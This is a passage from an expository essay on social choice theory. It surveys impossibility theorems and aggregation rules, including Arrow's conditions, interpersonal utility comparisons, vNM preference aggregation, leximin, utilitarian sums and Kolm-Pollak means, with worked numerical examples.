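Baccelli explains why these comparisons are available even when every scale is arbitrary. In Profile 1, B lies 60 per cent of the way from worst to best for person 1, while C lies 30 per cent of the way up for person 2. These percentages are ratios between gaps, so they are the same on all permitted scales, and we can meaningfully say that the first is higher. Numerical independence prevents the group from using them, because calculating them requires the best and worst alternatives. Giving up independence is therefore a way of introducing comparisons between people,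 not an alternative to doing so. Arrow conceded this in 1967, writing that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already doubted that the broad claim was very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that a rule that picks a dictator compares only people's names, and that non-dictatorship excludes such rules.

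This reply saves the broad claim from triviality without adding anything to Arrow's theorem. Baccelli counts a rule as comparing welfare whenever it violates ordinal non-comparability, and as comparing other personal data whenever it violates numerical independence. Under these definitions, saying that every acceptable rule makes at least one of these comparisons restates Arrow's theorem, as Baccelli acknowledges. The definitions would also count Nebel's yardsticks as comparisons of welfare, which Nebel denies they are. Anyone assessing a rule that supposedly avoids comparisons can still use the broad claim as a reason to look for what the rule treats as equal between people, though the claim gives no reason to think those things really are equal.

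### When people's scales differ in type

So far everyone's scale has been of the same type, but one member of a group might provide utilities from lotteries while another provides only grades. Hedden and Nebel are mainly interested in a similar problem about concepts with several dimensions. A person's welfare, for example, might depend on pleasure, preference satisfaction and the contemplation of beauty. Pleasure might have a genuine zero, preference satisfaction might have meaningful gaps but no zero, and contemplation of beauty might have only an order. Each dimension then corresponds to a person, and the overall ranking to the group's ranking.

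One could reduce every scale to the poorest type, but this wastes information. One could also enrich the poorer scales, for instance by counting how many alternatives are worse, but this is arbitrary. An impossibility theorem that Anna Khmelnitskaya developed from 1996 onwards suggests that no better method exists. It applies to people divided into two or more subgroups, each with its own type of scale. Utility levels and differences may be fully comparable within a subgroup, but no comparisons are possible between subgroups. If a rule meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, Pareto indifference, numerical independence, weak Pareto, continuity and the invariance condition for these scales, then its ranking depends on one subgroup alone, and the others cannot even break ties.

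Suppose there are two subgroups and the status quo gives everyone zero. Write (1, −1) for an alternative that gives everyone in the first subgroup 1 and everyone in the second −1. Every type of scale in the theorem allows us to multiply all the numbers in a subgroup by the same positive factor, which leaves the status quo at zero. The rule must therefore rank (1, −1) and (0.001, −1,000) the same way against the status quo.

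Alternatives that help the first subgroup and hurt the second can't tie with the status quo. If (1, −1) did, so would (2, −0.5), and ranking the two equally would violate weak Pareto because everyone prefers (2, −0.5). So either the smallest gain to the first subgroup outweighs any loss to the second, or the reverse. Suppose the gain outweighs the loss. Then (0.001, −1,000) ranks above the status quo, and so does every alternative with the same loss and a still smaller gain. By continuity, (0, −1,000) must be at least as good as the status quo, so a loss to the second subgroup doesn't count even when the first neither gains nor loses.

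Dropping continuity allows some less one-sided rules. Hedden and Nebel describe one that first compares the lowest numbers in the first subgroup, then the sums in the second, then the second-lowest numbers in the first, and so on. Neither subgroup always gets its way, but the slightest fall in the first subgroup's lowest number outweighs any gain to the second. Hedden and Nebel find this too extreme for most purposes.

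Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the invariance condition, for the reason Morreau and Weymark gave. A rule can then use one fixed numerical representation for the dimension that has only an order, a fixed difference as the yardstick for the dimension with meaningful gaps, and a fixed amount for the dimension with a genuine zero, and add up the results. They offer this rule only to show that the remaining conditions are compatible, and do not recommend it for any particular concept. They regard the large number of possible rules as an advantage, since different concepts may need different ones. But a group of people who must agree on one rule still has to choose the yardsticks, and has even less to guide that choice when the scales are mixed.

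## When the result must itself be a preference

Suppose a group must choose between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. A ranking of A, B and C is not enough to determine the choice, but a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) preference is. The group might therefore want to combine its members' vNM preferences into a vNM preference of its own. This differs from averaging numbers because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary in the group's preference as well as in its members' preferences.

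### A preference has no size

The rows (1, 0.6, 0), (30, 22, 10) and (0.01, 0.006, 0) all describe the same vNM preference, since they lead to the same choices among lotteries. To average two people's preferences, the group has to pick one row for each person. Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, follows the usual practice of rescaling every row to run from 0 to 1, but assigns (0, 0, 0) to anyone who is indifferent among all the alternatives.

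The group can now add the rows, but it must still read the result as a preference, which loses information. Suppose one person has (1, 0.5, 0) and another has (0, 0.52, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.51, 0.5), so the three alternatives are about equally good on average. But when read as a preference, this mean is the same as (0, 1, 0), the preference of somebody who cares only about getting B.

### Samuelson's conjecture

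In 1967 Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would still hold if both people and society had vNM preferences. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, stated the conjecture precisely and proved it assuming a continuity condition.

Under their independence condition, if each person's preferences over the lotteries among a given set of alternatives are the same in two profiles, the group's preferences over those lotteries must also be the same in both. This seems to let the group use more information than Sen's framework, where it could use only two numbers from each person to compare A with B. When the group forms its preferences over lotteries among A, B and C, it can consider how far B lies between A and C for each person.

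But the condition also applies to sets of two alternatives. Anyone who prefers A to B prefers the lottery between them that gives A the higher chance, so a person's preferences over these lotteries show only how they rank A and B. The condition is therefore ordinal independence again for pairs, and Arrow's theorem then implies that one person's strict preferences among the alternatives always prevail.

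This leaves open how the group spaces the alternatives. With only three, it could copy person 1's ranking but always put the middle alternative halfway. In Profile 1 the group's utilities would then be (1, 0.5, 0) while person 1's are (1, 0.6, 0), so the group would not exactly copy anyone. With four alternatives, equal spacing gives 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. If person 1 ranks D last, the group places B halfway between C and A. If D moves up between A and B, the group places B only a third of the way from C to A, although nobody's preferences over lotteries among A, B and C have changed. By Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem, with four or more alternatives the group must copy one person's preference exactly, including the spacing.

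Their abstract states that the result is false without the assumption of continuity, which rules out jumps in the group's preference. Brandl and Brandt report in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) that Hylland showed this assumption to be unnecessary in a 1980 comment also titled *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*. The two claims can't both be true under exactly the same conditions.

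Continuity is unnecessary under the conditions described here, together with weak Pareto and an unrestricted domain of vNM preferences. Let person 1 be the one whose strict preferences prevail. If person 1 puts D slightly above B, so does the group, so an alternative's place in the group's preference can never fall when its place in person 1's preference rises. If B is 60 per cent of the way from C up to A, and D is halfway from C to B, then D is 30 per cent of the way from C to A. The group's percentages must multiply in the same way, and the same is true of distances measured down from A. If a rule for converting person 1's places into the group's never reverses their order and preserves this multiplication from both ends, it must leave the places unchanged. The theorem about dividing a fixed total did without continuity for a similar reason.

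Adding rows that run from 0 to 1 avoids the dictator by violating independence, as Profiles 1 and 2 show.

### Two exactly opposed preferences

In a 1985 paper, Chichilnisky drops independence but keeps continuity, and also requires anonymity and respect for unanimity. Respect for unanimity means that if everyone has exactly the same preference, the group has it too. This is weaker than Pareto, because it requires nothing when people agree about A and B but disagree about C. Chichilnisky proves that no rule has all three properties when the number of alternatives is finite and at least three.

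The difficulty is easiest to see with two people whose evaluations are exactly opposed. Adding their rows gives a tie among all three alternatives, but the slightest change in how one person rates B breaks the tie.

| Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | The same preference, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.51, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) | (1, 1.01, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.50, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) | (1, 1.00, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
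| (1, 0.49, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.99, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

Person 1's utilities and the sum barely change from one line to the next, but the group switches from wanting only B to wanting any option except B.

A different rule can't fix this. With three alternatives, the rows whose lowest value is 0 and highest is 1 form a closed loop. It goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) as B rises, to (0, 1, 0) as A falls, and then through (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) back to the start. The row (0, 0, 0) is not on the loop. A rule for two people has to choose a point between any two points on the loop. When the points are close together, the obvious choice is the middle of the shorter arc between them. When they are opposite each other, the two arcs are equally long, and a small movement of either point makes one of them shorter.

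Declaring the group indifferent when people are opposed does not help. They could gradually change their preferences until they agreed, without anyone becoming indifferent on the way. By unanimity the group would then have their common preference, so at some point the group's preference would have to jump from (0, 0, 0) to a point on the loop.

For three alternatives, a counting argument shows that no continuous rule works:

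1. Let one person's preference travel once around the loop while everyone else's stays put. The group's preference moves continuously and ends where it began, so it has gone around some whole number of times, w, counting backward trips as negative.
2. By anonymity, w is the same whoever makes the trip.
3. If all N people make the trip one after another, the group goes around Nw times. A gradual change of timetable turns this into everyone travelling together, and a whole number can't change gradually, so the group still goes around Nw times.
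4. When everyone travels together they always agree, so by unanimity the group goes around once. But Nw = 1 is impossible if N is at least 2 and w is a whole number.

Chichilnisky's own proof covers any finite number of alternatives. The rows then form the surface of a sphere. Earlier work by Chichilnisky had shown that a rule with the three properties requires a space that can shrink continuously to a point within itself, and this surface can't, although a solid ball can. With infinitely many alternatives, the obstacle disappears and such rules exist, though each is a limit of rules that violate unanimity on finite sets. Schmeidler and Kalai's impossibility result still holds in that case, because their independence condition lets one consider a few alternatives at a time.

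How much the jumps matter depends on what the sums mean. In the table, a group that wrongly picks A instead of B loses 0.01 out of about 1, so anyone who thinks the sums measure the stakes can accept a sudden change near a tie. But someone who thinks only the preferences have meaning cannot say the stakes are small. To them, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are opposite preferences, and a tiny error about person 1 can lead the group to act on the wrong one.

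### An indifferent member of a bloc

Decomposability lets a city calculate its mean from its districts' means and sizes. Mori asks whether preferences can also be combined in stages. The corresponding condition is *representative consistency*, which Christopher Chambers introduced in 2008. The population is divided into blocs, each bloc uses the rule to form its own preference, and that preference replaces those of its members. However the blocs are drawn, applying the rule to the whole population must then give the same result as it would have without them. If a rule fails this condition, whoever draws the boundaries can influence the outcome, as in gerrymandering.

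Relative utilitarianism, which adds rows that run from 0 to 1, fails the test with just three people. The first prefers x to y, the second is indifferent among all the alternatives, and the third prefers y to x. The first and third both put z halfway between x and y.

| | x | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers x | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers y | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

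The result is a tie. Now combine the first two people into a bloc. Their rows add up to (1, 0.5, 0), so the bloc's preference is the first person's preference. When it replaces both members' preferences, it counts twice:

| | x | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc member | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bloc member | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prefers y | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Now x wins. If the indifferent person had joined the third person instead, y would have won.

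Averaging the numbers would avoid this problem. The average of the bloc's rows is (0.5, 0.25, 0), and two copies add up to (1, 0.5, 0), which leaves the tie in place. But the bloc can report only a preference, and (0.5, 0.25, 0) expresses the same preference as (1, 0.5, 0). The second member's indifference should have halved the bloc's strength, but a preference cannot record that. Mori shows that the Borda count fails with a similar trio, so rankings have the same problem.

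Mori then proves that no rule does better if it also satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity and *neutrality*, which means that if alternatives exchange places in everyone's preferences, they also exchange places in the group's preference. This differs from neutrality in the single-profile theorems. For vNM preferences, the four conditions are incompatible when there are at least three alternatives and three people. For rankings, they are incompatible when there are at least four alternatives and the rule covers every finite group drawn from an infinite list of possible people. The proof assumes an infinite list because it relies on an earlier theorem of Chambers.

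Each of the four conditions is needed for the impossibility:

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the other three |
|---|---|
| Representative consistency | Relative utilitarianism |
| Weak Pareto | Always declare indifference |
| Anonymity | Put people in a fixed order and copy whoever comes first among those present |
| Neutrality | Put the possible preferences in a fixed order and adopt whichever comes first among those people hold |

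With three alternatives or fewer, two rules for rankings remain possible. One puts every alternative that is somebody's favourite in a tie at the top, then repeats this with the rest. The other does the same from the bottom. Both give a three-way tie for the rankings behind Profile 1.

For vNM preferences over at least three alternatives, *strong Pareto* rules out representative consistency even without anonymity or neutrality. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer one lottery to another if somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference, and to be indifferent if everyone is. The proof again uses an indifferent person, here person 3. Person 1 cares only about A, with utilities (1, 0, 0), and person 2 cares only about B, with utilities (0, 1, 0). Let r be the preference that persons 1 and 2 would form together.

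1. Put persons 1 and 2 in a bloc. Two people now have r and the third is indifferent, so by strong Pareto the whole group has r.
2. Put persons 1 and 3 in a bloc instead. By strong Pareto the bloc cares only about A, so by representative consistency the result would be the same if person 3 also had (1, 0, 0). The group therefore has r in that case too.
3. With person 3 now caring only about A, put persons 1 and 2 in a bloc again. Two people have r, the third has (1, 0, 0), and the group still has r.

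But this violates strong Pareto. Suppose r is (1, 1, 0). Then r ranks an even chance of A or C equally with an even chance of B or C, while person 3 prefers the gamble with A in it. The group should prefer that gamble too, but it is indifferent because its preference is r. For any other r, strong Pareto still puts A and B above C, and one can adjust the chances to find two gambles that create the same conflict.

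With two alternatives the conflict disappears, but only two rules meet both conditions. In one, x wins if anyone strictly prefers it, and y wins only if somebody prefers y and nobody prefers x. The other reverses the roles of x and y. Mori notes that such a rule could protect a status quo, since one person's objection to a change is enough to block it.

### A rule that survives if preferences may be cyclic

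Brandl and Brandt keep Arrow's conditions and relax what counts as a preference. Their outcomes are lotteries over a finite set of alternatives, or divisions of something like time or money among them. Preferences over these outcomes must be continuous and convex, which roughly means that they still hold when outcomes change slightly or are mixed, but they need not be transitive. Such preferences can still guide a person's or group's choice. If any mixture of the available outcomes may be chosen, there is at least one to which no other is preferred, as the economist Hugo Sonnenschein showed in the 1970s.

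Instead of giving each lottery a number, Brandl and Brandt give a number to each pair. They write φ(p, q) for the degree to which somebody prefers lottery p to lottery q. It is positive if the person prefers p and negative if the person prefers q, and φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). For lotteries, φ is the average over the alternatives they may yield:

φ(p, q) = the sum of p(a) q(b) φ(a, b) over all a and b,

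where p(a) is the chance that p yields a, and q(b) is the chance that q yields b. VNM preferences are the special case in which φ(p, q) is the expected utility of p minus that of q.

Brandl and Brandt require strong Pareto, anonymity and the same independence condition as Schmeidler and Kalai. They also assume that the permitted preferences are varied enough. For example, people can rank the alternatives in any order and can hold the reverse of any permitted preference. With at least four alternatives, they prove that a rule meeting these conditions can exist only if φ(a, b) is always 1, 0 or −1. A person must then prefer p to q exactly when they are more likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q than the reverse.

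With at least five alternatives, the only rule that then meets the conditions is to add up everyone's φ. Brandl and Brandt call it *pairwise utilitarianism*. The group prefers one lottery to another if, when we draw an alternative from each and pick a person at random, that person is more likely to prefer the first lottery's alternative than the second's. When each lottery yields one alternative for certain, this is majority rule.

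Their main example is a committee of 100 delegates who must divide a national budget and have four proposals.

| Number of delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, a margin of 40. B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 10, so majority voting produces a cycle. D loses heavily to A and C and beats B only narrowly. Pairwise utilitarianism picks a mixture of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. Each proposal in the cycle gets a share proportional to the margin between the other two, so the mixture ties with A, B and C and beats D. If A, B and C give education 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the budget, the mixture gives it 25 per cent. Withdrawing D does not change the result.

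The rule ignores how strongly people prefer one alternative to another, so it gives A, B and C a chance of one third each in both Profile 1 and Profile 2. It also assumes that anyone who ranks the alternatives A, B, C is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. Person 1 in Profile 2 would take B for certain over an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of C, but under pairwise utilitarianism's assumptions would have to choose the gamble. The theorem therefore shows which other preferences people would need to have for Arrow's conditions to be compatible, but not how to combine the vNM preferences of the people in the two profiles.

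These preferences can also be cyclic for a single person. Suppose somebody ranks four alternatives a, b, c, d and compares three lotteries:

- p yields c for certain.
- q yields a with probability 0.4 and d otherwise.
- r yields b with probability 0.6 and d otherwise.

The person prefers p to q, because p wins with probability 0.6, and q to r, because q wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.36. But the person also prefers r to p, because r wins with probability 0.6. Brandl and Brandt reply that transitivity is convenient but not essential to rational choice, and they cite experiments in which people's choices show this pattern. They add that if every mixture of the three lotteries were available, the person could choose the best mixture and refuse to trade, so nobody could exploit the person by offering one swap after another. That reply works for lotteries and budgets that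 a group can mix freely, but if only p, q and r are on offer, the person has no best choice.

When applied to budgets, the model also does not allow for diminishing returns, or for spending on one department to make spending on another more useful. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge this limitation.

If both the members and the group must have vNM preferences, Arrow's conditions and anonymity can hold together only if each person divides the alternatives into good and bad ones and is indifferent within each class. With at least four alternatives and all such divisions allowed, Brandl and Brandt prove that the only rule meeting these conditions is approval voting, which gives each alternative one point for every person who counts it as good. This is the same as scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up. Independence holds because nobody places an alternative between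 the best and the worst, so the group has no spacing between utilities to ignore.

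## Which average fits which comparisons between people

A group can avoid a dictator by allowing some comparisons between its members' utilities, and the comparisons it allows determine which averages it can use. Suppose two people have utilities of 9 and 1 for alternative x, and 4 and 4 for alternative y. The arithmetic mean is 5 for x and 4 for y, so x wins. The geometric mean is 3 for x and 4 for y, and the lowest utility is 1 for x and 4 for y, so y wins under both of these rules.

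Changing people's scales can reverse these results. The table uses the sum and the product, which rank alternatives the same way as the arithmetic and geometric means.

| Change of scale | x | y | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | x | y | y |
| Halve person 1's numbers | (4.5, 1) | (2, 4) | y | y | y |
| Multiply person 2's numbers by 10 | (9, 10) | (4, 40) | y | y | x |
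| Add 100 to person 2's numbers | (9, 101) | (4, 104) | x | x | x |
| Take everyone's square roots | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | tie | y | y |

Ranking options by the sum of people's utilities depends on the units of each person's scale but not on where its zero is. The opposite is true of the product. Ranking by the minimum depends on who is worse off, so changing one person's scale can reverse the ranking. Taking the square root of everyone's utilities can't reverse it, because that never changes which of two numbers is lower.

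### A common unit leads to the sum

Suppose people's utilities have a common unit, but each person's zero is arbitrary. The group's ranking of two utility vectors should then stay the same if we add a different constant to each person's utilities in both vectors. Ranking vectors by their sum is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with anonymity and weak Pareto.

The vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2) have the same sum. Subtracting 2 from person 1's numbers and 1 from person 2's turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which tie by anonymity because one is a rearrangement of the other. So (3, 1) and (2, 2) tie as well.

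This works for any two vectors with equal sums. If person 1 has t more in the first vector, person 2 has t less, and subtracting the lower of each person's two numbers leaves (t, 0) and (0, t). If the sums differ, as they do for x and y, we first lower both numbers in (9, 1) by 1. The result, (8, 0), has the same sum as (4, 4), so the two tie. By weak Pareto, (9, 1) ranks above (8, 0), and therefore above (4, 4).

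With more people, the argument may take several rounds. Compare A's column in Profile 1, (1, 0, 0.8), with (0.6, 1, 0.2), which has the same sum. Anonymity lets us sort each vector from highest to lowest, which gives (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0.2). Subtracting the lower number in each position from both vectors leaves (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2), which tie. With N people, at most N rounds of sorting and subtracting reduce both vectors to zeros.

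d’Aspremont and Gevers published the general theorem in 1977, using a proof that the mathematician John Milnor had devised in 1954. An ordering of utility vectors meets weak Pareto, anonymity and invariance to separate changes of zero and a common change of unit if and only if it ranks them by their sums. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, show that the separate changes of zero are enough. If we drop anonymity, people can have different weights, and a weighted sum decides whenever the weighted sums differ.

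The theorem depends heavily on the invariance condition. Someone who values equality would choose (2, 2) over (3, 1). But if each person's zero is arbitrary, two people who both have a utility of 2 aren't necessarily equally well off, so equality gives no reason to prefer (2, 2). This is a good argument when nobody can compare levels of welfare. When people can compare them, the condition discards relevant information, and the theorem gives no reason to be indifferent between (3, 1) and (2, 2).

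Adding utilities also requires knowing more than whose gain or loss is larger. If a change would cause persons 2 and 3 to lose 4 and 3, a gain of either 5 or 10 for person 1 would be larger than each loss, but only a gain of 10 would exceed their total of 7. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) proves that if a group may use only the order of people's gains and losses between the two alternatives it is comparing, the only rules that satisfy Arrow's other conditions give two people equal weight and ignore everyone else.

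Other alternatives can supply the missing information. If a third alternative is better for person 2 than the status quo by 3, the amount person 3 would lose, then person 2's distance from the changed situation up to that alternative is 4 + 3 = 7. The group can compare this single distance with person 1's gain. Numerical independence allows this because it restricts only how the group uses the numbers for two alternatives, not how anyone arrived at them. Roberts notes that few people realise how much the usual approach relies on other alternatives.

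### When only levels are comparable

Now suppose the group can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much. Its ranking must then stay the same when we apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. Such a function can keep 4 at 4, lower 9 to 4.01 and lower 1 to −1,000. So if the group prefers (9, 1) to (4, 4), it must also prefer (4.01, −1,000) to (4, 4). Similarly, if it prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1), it must also prefer (4, 4) to (1,000, 3.99). It can't declare a tie, because (10, 2) would then also tie with (4, 4), and so with (9, 1), although weak Pareto ranks (10, 2) above (9, 1). The group must therefore give one of the two people absolute priority.

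Blackorby and Bossert report that, for any number of people, the only rules that satisfy anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity compare alternatives by the number at a single rank position in each column. That position can be the lowest, the highest, the median if the number of people is odd, or any other fixed position. Ranking by the lowest number is called *maximin*, and economists often associate it with the philosopher John Rawls.

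Maximin ties (9, 4) with (4, 4), although the first is better for person 1 and no worse for person 2. *Leximin* avoids this by comparing the second-lowest numbers when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks (9, 4) above (4, 4) but (9, 3.99) below (4, 4), so it violates continuity. In Profiles 1 and 2, each column contains a 0 and a 1, so leximin, the median and the sum all rank the alternatives by the remaining number.

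With at least three people, leximin is the only rule that respects comparisons of levels and meets four other conditions. Two of these are anonymity and strong Pareto, and the other two are new:

- *Minimal equity*: there is at least one case in which two people's interests conflict, nobody else is affected, and the group accepts the alternative that is better for the worse-off person and leaves that person still worse off than the other.
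- *Separability*: if some people are equally well off under both alternatives, how well off they are makes no difference to the ranking.

The median violates separability. If we add a third person who has 0 under both x and y, the medians are 1 and 4, so y wins. If that person has 10 under both instead, the medians are 9 and 4, so x wins. Under leximin, y wins in both cases.

In 1976 Hammond derived leximin without an invariance condition. He instead required the worse-off person to prevail in every conflict of the kind that minimal equity describes, which is already most of what leximin demands. d'Aspremont and Gevers report the usual objection that maximin and leximin both let the slightest gain for the worst-off person outweigh very large losses for everybody else. The invariance condition makes such extremes unavoidable, so they may be a reason not to restrict the group to comparisons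 of levels.

### Separate units and a meaningful zero

When utilities are positive and have meaningful zeros but arbitrary units, the group can use the geometric mean. The proof for the sum works here with division in place of subtraction. For example, (8, 2) and (4, 4) have the same product. Dividing person 1's numbers by 4 and person 2's by 2 gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which tie by anonymity, so the original pair ties too. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the theorem for sums becomes a theorem for geometric means. Without anonymity, but with continuity and strong Pareto, d'Aspremont and Gevers obtain weighted products.

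One way to get a meaningful zero is to measure each person's gain over some fixed alternative, as the mathematician John Nash did for bargaining in 1950. The product of the gains then ranks the alternatives in the same order whatever zeros and units people choose, because a change of zero shifts the fixed alternative's number too. This is consistent with Sen's theorem because the rule violates numerical independence. When it compares two alternatives, it also uses the numbers for a third, the fixed one.

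*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) applies this rule to games. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the best total payoff the players could reach and the worst total they get when each pursues their own interest. In a two-player example, this ratio is 6/4. Tripling player 1's payoffs doesn't affect what either player would do, but it changes the ratio to 13/8. If the players' payoffs are multiplied together instead of added, the ratio is 9/4 both before and after the tripling. Shilov and colleagues add that interpreting such a ratio as the true loss from uncoordinated behaviour still requires knowing how the players' utilities compare.

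The choice of the fixed alternative can change which alternative wins. If it gives both people 0, the gains are (9, 1) for x and (4, 4) for y, and y wins by 16 to 9. If it gives person 1 a utility of 3.5 and person 2 a utility of 0, the gains are (5.5, 1) and (0.5, 4), and x wins by 5.5 to 2. Person 1 then gets the alternative they prefer because they have more to fall back on. That may describe bargaining fairly well, but it is a doubtful principle for deciding what is best for the group. The rule also doesn't rank alternatives that leave somebody no better off than the fixed one.

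### Comparing both levels and gains

If everyone uses the same scale, the group can compare both levels and gains between people. The zero and unit may still be arbitrary, as long as any change to them applies to everybody. This allows more rules, including one that gives the lower of two numbers a weight of two thirds and the higher a weight of one third. Under that rule, x scores 3.67 and y scores 4, so y wins.

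Separability excludes that kind of rule when there are at least three people. Blackorby and colleagues defend separability using the weaker condition that a decision should not depend on how well dead people lived if the decision does not affect them. They also assume that two histories are equally good if everyone's lifetime utility is the same in both, even if people live at different times. We can then imagine that all unaffected people lived and died before the decision, so their utilities shouldn't matter either.

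With at least three people, separability, continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto imply that the group ranks alternatives by

g(u₁) + … + g(u_N),

where g is some continuous increasing function. Quasi-arithmetic means produce the same orderings. The invariance condition then narrows down g. If the common zero and unit are both arbitrary, g must be a straight line, which gives the sum.

If the unit is fixed and only the common zero is arbitrary, g can also be an exponential function. The *Kolm-Pollak family*, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, uses g(u) = −e^(−γu) with γ above zero, and includes the sum as the limit when γ approaches zero. As γ grows, the ranking approaches maximin. In the example of x and y, x ranks higher when γ is 0.1 and y ranks higher when γ is 0.2. Adding 100 to everyone's numbers doesn't change either result, but doubling them has the same effect as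 doubling γ, so the unit can't be arbitrary. Blackorby and Bossert state that the conditions leave only this family. However, g(u) = e^(γu) also meets the conditions and favours inequality, so the result needs a further condition to exclude it.

If instead the common zero is fixed and the unit is arbitrary, g can be a power such as the square root. The square roots then sum to 4 for both x and y, so they tie. Doubling everyone's numbers preserves the tie, but adding 100 to everyone's numbers ranks x above y.

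| What is comparable | Harmless changes | Rules that remain | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | A separate increasing function for each person, or only aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Copying one person's ranking | Weak Pareto, continuity |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | One rank position, such as the minimum or median | Anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Leximin | Anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability |
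| Gains | auᵢ + bᵢ | Sum | Anonymity, weak Pareto |
| Levels and gains | auᵢ + b | Sum | Anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability |
| Levels and gains, in a fixed unit | uᵢ + b | Kolm-Pollak family, including the sum | The same four, and no favouring of inequality |
| Levels and gains, with a fixed common zero | auᵢ | Sums of powers, including the sum | The same four |
| Each person's ratios to a fixed zero, all numbers positive | aᵢuᵢ | Geometric mean | Anonymity, weak Pareto |

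In the fifth line, continuity excludes leximin. Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that replacing continuity with minimal equity leaves only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever the sums differ.

### Where a common unit could come from

The table shows what follows from each kind of comparison, but not which comparisons people can make. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* suggests a way to get a common unit from people's preferences alone. Suppose each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus some function of their other goods. A utility gain of t is then worth exactly t more units of money to each person. The paper extends this to any way of changing an alternative by t units that raises everyone's utility by t, whether or not it involves money. A planner who uses the resulting comparisons and otherwise keeps Arrow's conditions must rank alternatives by the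 sum of people's utilities.

But the same preferences can allow several common units, and the resulting sums usually disagree. For preferences among lotteries, one unit gives the sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities that the economist John Harsanyi defended, another gives relative utilitarianism, and a third gives Nash's product, which is a sum of logarithms. The paper concedes that choosing between them takes further economic or moral considerations. Even a single common unit would determine only what the sum is. If the unit is a pound, for example, an extra pound counts the same for a millionaire as for someone who can't afford food.

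This also weakens an argument that Blackorby and colleagues make for the plain sum. They prove that using the sum of g(u) requires a common unit for g(u), and they find it hard to see why g(u) would have one unless g is a straight line. But if u is only one of several possible scales, we have no general reason to expect u to have a common unit rather than its logarithm.

A group may also know roughly how people's units of utility compare. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total loss of the other Romans. Roberts describes Sen's proposal to rank one alternative above another only when every plausible comparison of units supports that ranking. Suppose person 1 gains 5 units and person 2 loses 3 when the group moves from y to x. Then x has the higher sum if person 1's unit is worth more than 0.6 of person 2's. A group that is sure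 the ratio lies between 0.7 and 1.4 can rank x above y. If the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the group must leave x and y unranked.

### What the sum ignores

The sum does not depend on who gets the utility. In an example from the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, giving one person 101 and another 0 is better than giving both 50, because the sum is higher. Blackorby and colleagues show, without assuming any invariance condition, that the sum is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto and counts a gain or loss of a given size the same whoever has it. But a group that accepts this second requirement must treat (5, 5), (9, 1) and (10, 0) as equally good, which critics of the sum reject.

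Utilitarians reply that the objection confuses utility with income. Suppose two people share £100 and each person's utility is the square root of their income. Giving everything to one person yields a total utility of 10, while an equal split yields about 14.1. The sum favours equal incomes because an extra pound adds more utility for someone with less money. If the utilities 9 and 1 already reflect this, discounting the 9 because that person is well off would count diminishing value twice.

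This reply works well when people benefit from income in the same way. But suppose a disability halves the utility person 2 gets from any income. Dividing £100 to maximize the sum then gives £80 to person 1 and £20 to person 2, and their utilities are about 8.9 and 2.2. Person 2, who was already at a disadvantage, also gets less money. Sen raised this objection in 1973, and the diminishing value of income doesn't answer it. A utilitarian has to accept the result or argue that the utility numbers are wrong.

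The reply also makes a utilitarian's aversion to income inequality depend entirely on the curvature of the utility functions. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that someone has to choose these functions.

Rules that depend on how utility is distributed also have limitations. Roberts considers a group that can compare both levels and gains, but whose common zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose the group regards (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, as they are under the rule with weights of two thirds and one third. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 turns these vectors into (10, 10) and (9, 12), so those must tie too. Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 shows that (10, 10) must also tie with (6, 18). The better-off person has to gain 2 for every 1 that the worse-off person loses, however far apart they already are. The group therefore cannot become more averse to inequality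 as inequality grows.

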